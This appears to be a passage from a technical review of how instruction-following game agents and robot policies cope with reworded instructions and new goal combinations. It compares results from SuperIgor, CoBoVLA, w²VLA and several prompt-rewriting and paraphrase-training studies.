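People wrote the oracle plans, which show how well the policy can do when the planner makes no mistakes. In the main chart, agents with oracle plans score 0.43 on training combinations and about 0.22 on new ones, while SuperIgor scores 0.21 on training combinations and 0.12 to 0.17 on new ones. Volovikova and colleagues think the gap on training combinations is so wide partly because SuperIgor's policy has to learn up to 20 plans per instruction, while the oracle agent learns one.

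The oracle agent loses half its success on new combinations of goals, which is surprising because it receives correct plans one step at a time and has practised the goals in those combinations. If a stepwise policy only needed to master each subtask, the agent should do about as well on a new combination as on a familiar one.

The new combinations may just be harder, but the policy may also have learned to carry out each subtask only in the situations that its training plans led to. An agent that has always made a stone sword with a full inventory may struggle to make one after spending its time looking for a cow. In that case, 20 different plans would give SuperIgor's policy more varied practice, as its researchers suggest.

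They go further and say that SuperIgor generalises to new goals better than the oracle agent. It doesn't in absolute terms, since 0.22 is higher than 0.17. The claim has to rest on the share of success that each agent keeps, and that depends on which of SuperIgor's scores we use. The paper gives different numbers for what appear to be similar settings:

| Where the score appears | Single goals | Training combinations | New combinations |
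|---|---|---|---|
| Main chart, first cycle | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.07 | – |
| Main chart, second cycle | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Comparison at equal policy training | – | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Comparison with language models acting alone, first cycle | 0.56 | 0.23 | – |

Some of these differences may come from the input, because the comparison with language models used a version of SuperIgor that works from pixels, while at least one other experiment used a symbolic description of the game. The baseline scores also vary between experiments. Instruction-conditioned agents score 0.10 to 0.19 on single goals in the main results, but PPO-T scores 0.03 and FiLM 0.06 in the table on costs, perhaps because only one set of numbers includes the softer DONE rule.

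On new combinations, the oracle agent keeps 51% of its training success. SuperIgor keeps between 57% and 81% if its training score is 0.21, as in the main chart, which supports the claim. If its training score is 0.36, as in the equal-training comparison, it keeps 47%, slightly less than the oracle agent. The rewording result is less affected by this discrepancy because its two scores, 0.21 and 0.20, come from the same chart.

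## What else keeps a change of wording from reaching the policy?

SuperIgor probably held its score on reworded goals because its planner gives each subtask the same name every time. To handle rewording, other systems rephrase the goal before anything acts on it, restrict the planner, replace text with codes, or train the policy on more wordings. Nearly all the evidence comes from agents that learned from demonstrations, so the gains may differ in size for an agent like PPO-T+.

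### Rewriting the instruction

The simplest remedy is to reword the instruction and leave the policy unchanged. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tried this in simulation with two robot policies, π0 and π0.5. In their initial tests, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". More ordinary wording isn't always better. In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" only 6% of the time.

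A person would struggle to guess such preferences, so Watts and Cui inferred them by testing the policy. For π0, they wrote many wordings of eight simulated tasks and ran the policy 36 times on each wording. For about 200 other tasks they had only recordings of a real robot, so they scored each wording by how closely π0's gripper commands matched the recorded ones. Claude, a language model, then turned the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as using "plate" instead of "dish" and "on" instead of "onto". Before each episode, a language model rewrites the policy's instruction once according to the rules, which takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds.

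With π0.5, a similar procedure raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten tasks from the policy's training, removing about two thirds of the failures. Most of that gain may come from one rule, which replaces "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" and raised success by 45 points on about nine test sentences. If all nine belong to the 100 sentences for familiar tasks, this rule accounts for about 4 of the 4.2 points. On ten tasks outside the policy's training, the rules made no measurable difference.

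The test with π0 is harder and includes sentences from real users. People aged 11 to 85 watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask for it, and their typing errors were kept. The table gives approximate success rates in percent on 12 tasks that were not used to derive the rules. The last two columns are calculated from the relative gains that Watts and Cui report with Claude as the rewriter.

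| Source of the wording | Unchanged | Rewritten without the rules | Rewritten with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model, deliberately convoluted | 24.5 | 24 | 31 |
| People | 23.0 | 25 | 28 |
| A language model, everyday style | 26.0 | 30 | 31 |

The rules account for the whole gain on convoluted sentences, but most of the gain on everyday sentences from a language model comes from rewriting them, even without the rules. Even with the rules, π0 stays below the 36.1% success it reached with the benchmark's own instructions. Rewriting those instructions without the rules lowered success to 30.5%, although this comparison rests on only one sentence per task.

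No rewriting can do better than the best available wording. For a task $t$ with standard instruction $\ell_t$, the most that wording alone can add is

$$\max_{\ell\in L_t} S_t(\ell)-S_t(\ell_t),$$

where $L_t$ contains every sentence that expresses the same goal and $S_t$ is the success rate. Watts and Cui estimated this with a search that wrote 16 sentences at a time and used the results to write the next 16. For π0.5, the best wording raised success from 97% to 99% on familiar tasks and from 52% to 66% on unfamiliar ones. So about a third of attempts at unfamiliar tasks fail for reasons that the search couldn't fix with words.

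For π0, wording mattered much more. With standard instructions, it did 21 points worse on tasks that name objects absent from its training language than on the others. With the best wording for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. An agent that seems unable to handle a new goal can therefore be failing largely because of how the goal is worded, which is also a concern for CrafText's new-combination test.

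Some effects of wording don't follow a general rule. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. A rule about adding the color can therefore only help on average, unless it is specific to the task, in which case it won't carry over to new tasks.

CrafText's prompt for GPT-4 already includes a rule of this kind, to replace incorrect terms with their Craftax equivalents. But that rule isn't based on evidence of which words PPO-T+'s policy handles well. The same procedure could provide that evidence by scoring different wordings of the plan.

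### Planning in familiar subtasks

A planner can do the rewriting as it plans, provided it describes new requests in subtasks the policy knows. *Plan, Eliminate, and Track* (Wu, Min and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this. Its agent, which does household tasks in ALFWorld, was trained on goals written from templates that state goals in only 12 ways. It was then tested on goals written by people, which included 66 verbs and 189 nouns that never occurred in training.

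The planner was a language model with 530 billion parameters. For each goal, it received the five most similar training goals with their correct subtasks, followed by the question of which steps the new goal requires. A second language model hid objects that seemed irrelevant to the current subtask and decided when the subtask was finished. The policy learned by imitating recorded solutions. The comparison is with a version of GPT-2 that learned from the same kind of recordings and had no planner. Success rates are in percent:

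| Agent | Template goals, familiar rooms | Template goals, new rooms | Human goals, familiar rooms | Human goals, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, Eliminate, and Track | 70 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 60 |
| GPT-2 without a planner | 91 | 95 | 42 | 57 |

Wu and colleagues summarise this as a 15% improvement on human goals. That figure matches the average of two relative gains, 25% in familiar rooms (10.5 percentage points) and 5% in new ones (3 points). If each set of human goals has roughly 140 tasks, as the template sets do, the standard error of each difference is about 6 points, so the gain in new rooms could easily be chance.

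The drop from template goals to human goals is more informative. The agent with a planner kept 75% of its success in familiar rooms and 89% in new ones, while GPT-2 kept 46% and 60%. But GPT-2 fitted the template goals much more closely, which may explain part of its larger drop, as with FiLM in CrafText. Wu and colleagues don't separate template goals from human ones when they remove the planner, so we can't tell how much of the robustness comes from the planner.

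Their planner was also much less consistent on goals written by people, producing the reference subtasks only 40% to 49% of the time, compared with at least 98% on template goals. Some of the mismatches were harmless synonyms. When a person wrote "chill a cup", the planner produced "chill the mug" instead of the training wording, "cool the mug". The five examples made familiar subtasks more likely but didn't guarantee them, so the person's verb reached the policy unchanged.

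The policy tolerated some differences in the plans. In familiar rooms, it succeeded on 52.5% of human goals although only 40% of the plans matched the reference, so at least 12.5% of these tasks succeeded with a different plan. A smaller planner, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, was much less reliable. In familiar rooms, it matched 99% of the reference plans for template goals but only 5% for human goals. A planner's accuracy on standard wording is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual wording.

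A planner that must choose skills from a fixed list can't pass an unlisted verb like "chill" to the policy. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a planner turns each request into pairs of a skill and an object, such as `place_into` and "blue plate". The skills come from the list that the robot policy, w²VLA, was trained on. The object names are free text, and a frozen model that connects words with images finds the object in the camera picture. A program can catch an unlisted skill before the robot moves, but not a listed skill that is wrong for the task.

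On LIBERO-Plus, the success rates in percent were:

| Policy | Original tasks | Language changes |
|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| OTTER, an instruction-conditioned policy with a frozen encoder | 77.2 | 20.6 |

A drop of exactly zero doesn't show that the policy is robust to rewording, because the set-up makes that result almost inevitable. For each task, the policy received a fixed skill and object description that a language model had prepared. The appendix describes the result as a property of the interface and leaves understanding free language to the planner. The score doesn't measure how often a planner would produce the same description from the reworded sentences.

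The simulator also supplied the objects' exact locations, because the frozen model couldn't recognise LIBERO's crude graphics. In the ten grocery tasks, the model's best guess for the object's position was wrong in all 3,775 steps. With the locations given, an unusual name for an object couldn't hurt performance, although object names caused the largest losses in ALFWorld and LIBERO-Para.

### Codes in place of words

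When a planner outputs text, its wording can still vary. The robot policy in *CoBoVLA* (Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal, 2026) instead uses a text encoder to turn each step of an instruction into six codes, each a number from 1 to 32. One network uses the codes and camera images to choose a sequence of short movements, and another carries them out. Neither network receives any words.

The codes come from training on paraphrases. Claude wrote about 27,000 of them for 231 instructions, including 191 that recombine LIBERO's objects and actions and have no demonstrations. During training, the codes for one paraphrase had to predict the codes for another paraphrase of the same instruction, and a decoder had to be able to write the second paraphrase from the codes of the first. The encoder first produces an ordinary vector $v$ and then replaces it with the closest of 32 learned vectors $c_1,\dots,c_{32}$:

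$$z=\arg\max_{k}\,\cos(v,c_k).$$

Rewording an instruction shifts $v$ a little. As long as the same $c_k$ is still closest to $v$, the code and everything the rest of the robot receives stay the same. A smaller encoder then learned to output these codes directly for instructions with one or more steps.

CoBoVLA succeeded in 91.4% of episodes with the standard LIBERO-Goal instructions and 81.1% with the 4,092 reworded ones in LIBERO-Para. The best earlier result on LIBERO-Para was 76.0%, from Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Arora and colleagues ran each reworded sentence only once, while earlier results average five runs, but this adds little noise to a total over 4,092 sentences. The difference in training matters more, because CoBoVLA's encoder had trained on more than 100 paraphrases of each of the ten instructions, while Xiaomi's policy had no further training for the test. Arora and colleagues removed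 the few paraphrases that also occur in LIBERO-Para, but the encoder had still been trained on the same ten tasks.

Because anyone can read the codes, CoBoVLA provides what CrafText lacks, a count of how often rewording changes the policy's input:

| Codes for the reworded sentence | Share of sentences | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the standard instruction | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Different | 15.5% | 27.2% |

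The two rows combine to give the total, since $0.845\times0.910+0.155\times0.272\approx0.811$. When the codes are right, new wording does no damage. Almost all of the loss comes from the encoder, which could be improved with more text and no new demonstrations.

The closest-vector rule also makes some errors worse. If $v$ shifts far enough, the codes become those of a different task, and the robot performs that task instead. This happened with 181 sentences, and none of those episodes succeeded. When "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", 32 of 34 sentences received the codes for putting the bowl on the plate.

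Arora and colleagues also trained a version that passes on $v$ itself instead of the codes. On 200 reworded sentences, it succeeded 65.5% of the time, compared with 77% for the version with codes, and it did worse on standard instructions too. Each version had only one training run, but this is the most direct evidence here that forcing similar inputs to become identical helps a policy. They mention but didn't try a simpler alternative, which is to match each sentence to the closest of the ten original instructions and give that instruction to a strong existing policy. With only ten tasks, this might do just as well.

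### Training on more wordings

All of these remedies keep unfamiliar text away from the policy. Training can instead make more text familiar to it, usually through *paraphrase augmentation*, which pairs each demonstration or task with several wordings. This removed OpenVLA's 38-point loss on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, but other results are less encouraging.

Arora and colleagues gave SmolVLA, a small robot policy, extra training on the same paraphrases that trained CoBoVLA's encoder. Success on 200 reworded sentences rose from 8% to 36.5%, while success on standard instructions fell from 83% to 67%. CoBoVLA reached 78.5% on the same 200 sentences, so a lack of paraphrases doesn't explain SmolVLA's lower score. Perhaps a small network that has to learn language and movement together can't easily improve one without making the other worse. The extra training was also short, at 3,000 steps, although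 the loss had stopped falling by then.

Training on rephrased instructions can raise a policy's average success while leaving it sensitive to particular words. The π0 policy that Watts and Cui studied had already been trained this way, which they estimate improved its success on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. Yet a single edit could still change its success rate by up to 61 points, as in the eggplant example, where the rate was 69% with "purple" and 8% without it.

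These swings were much more common on tasks from the policy's training. Watts and Cui tested π0.5, which trained on LIBERO, on 426 pairs of sentences that differ by one edit. On training tasks, 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about what chance alone would produce at their threshold. This fits the idea that a policy becomes sensitive to wording by learning its training sentences too closely. But the same pattern would appear if the policy mostly ignored the instruction on unfamiliar tasks.

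For agents that learn from a sparse reward, extra wordings also slow training. The contrastive loss of Aissi and colleagues avoids much of this. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the model's internal representations of one situation in text formats $i$ and $j$, and let $z'_i$ represent a different situation in format $i$. The added loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2-\lVert z_i-z'_i\rVert^2+1\big).$$

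The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the different situation exceeds the squared distance to the reformatted one by at least 1. For example, if those squared distances are 1.2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.3, and training continues to adjust the representations. In the main version, the model played the game in only one format, and the other three were used only in this loss. It still did better on a fifth, unfamiliar format than a model that had practised in all four.

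The method requires pairs of texts that mean the same thing. A faulty paraphrase that turns "left of the furnace" into "north of the furnace" would teach the model to treat two different goals as the same. To use the method with PPO-T+, a researcher would also have to unfreeze the encoder or add a trainable layer after it.

### Stable plans or new goals

The remedies that most completely keep rewording from reaching the policy limit the messages it can receive. When fewer messages are possible, two sentences with the same meaning are more likely to produce the same message, but so are two sentences with different meanings, and some goals can't be expressed at all.

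CoBoVLA may give two different goals the same codes. Each of its ten tasks has six codes, all identical except the fourth. "Put the bowl on the plate" is coded as five 13s with a 27 in fourth place, and "put the wine bottle on the rack" as five 13s with a 17 in fourth place. In the two tasks that end on top of the cabinet, the fourth code is again 27 for the bowl and 17 for the bottle. If that pattern holds, "put the wine bottle on the plate" would have the same codes as "put the wine bottle on the rack". The encoder may code this sentence differently, but the ten tasks never required it to distinguish the plate from the rack.

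With named subtasks, the limit is easier to see. A planner restricted to Crafter's achievements could write plans for most of CrafText's achievement and conditional goals, but not for building and localization, which make up 186 of the 476 goals, or 39%. If a closed list covers a share $c$ of the goals and the agent succeeds on $s_{\text{closed}}$ of those, it does better overall than an agent with free text when

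$$c\,s_{\text{closed}}>s_{\text{free}}.$$

If $c=0.61$ and $s_{\text{free}}=0.28$, which is PPO-T+'s result on new combinations, the closed agent would need to succeed on about 46% of the goals it can express. This estimate is rough because the Medium test doesn't contain the categories in exactly these proportions.

Free text doesn't guarantee that a policy can handle new goals either. On new building and localization goals, PPO-T+ scored only 0.04 and 0.02 higher than PPO-T, respectively. Limiting the vocabulary does little harm when the policy couldn't have used the extra words.

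A vocabulary can also be only partly closed. MobiAgent's catalogue and w²VLA's list both fix the verbs but leave the object names open. w²VLA's score fell by only 8.3% when the real robot was given objects that hadn't appeared in its demonstrations, such as a soda can. The open slot works there because the frozen model already learned about many objects in its own training. The planner could describe a new skill, but the frozen model's training doesn't cover the movements, so the policy would still have to learn them.

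Four of the systems in these studies have results for both kinds of novelty. Tasks and scoring differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

| System | What the policy receives | Familiar goals → reworded | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T+ | A plan in free text | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.28 |
| SuperIgor | Subtasks from its own bank | 0.21 → 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| CoBoVLA | Discrete codes | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.49 |
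| w²VLA | Skills from a closed list, free object names | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.92 |

CoBoVLA's new combinations are single sentences that ask for two familiar tasks in a row, and half of them join two LIBERO-Para paraphrases. The robot had no demonstrations of two tasks together, though the part that detects the end of a step had trained on the robot's own attempts at the same 16 pairs. The encoder identified both steps in the right order in 86% of the sentences, but the robot completed both in only 49% of episodes. In most failures, the robot had the right codes but couldn't handle the scene as the first step had left it. For example, it often opened a drawer and then knocked it shut while reaching for the bowl.

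w²VLA's score of 0.92 comes from a test in which a real robot had to apply a practised skill to an object it had practised only with another skill. The score gives partial credit for choosing the right object and the right movement. On the same test, π0.5 scored 0.38 and OTTER 0.31, mostly because they chose the right object but then repeated the movement they had learned with it. A restricted interface can therefore help with new combinations as well as new wording, as long as every part of the combination is in the vocabulary.

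None of these tests includes a goal that needs a subtask missing from the vocabulary, which is where a closed vocabulary should limit the agent most. Volovikova and colleagues built SuperIgor's new combinations from subtasks it had practised, and the other three tests also recombine familiar parts. No one compared open and closed vocabularies within a single system on both new goals and new wording. CoBoVLA's comparison of codes with continuous vectors comes closest, but Arora and colleagues ran it only on the ten familiar tasks, in standard and reworded form. It is therefore unknown how much a closed vocabulary limits the goals an agent can reach in practice.
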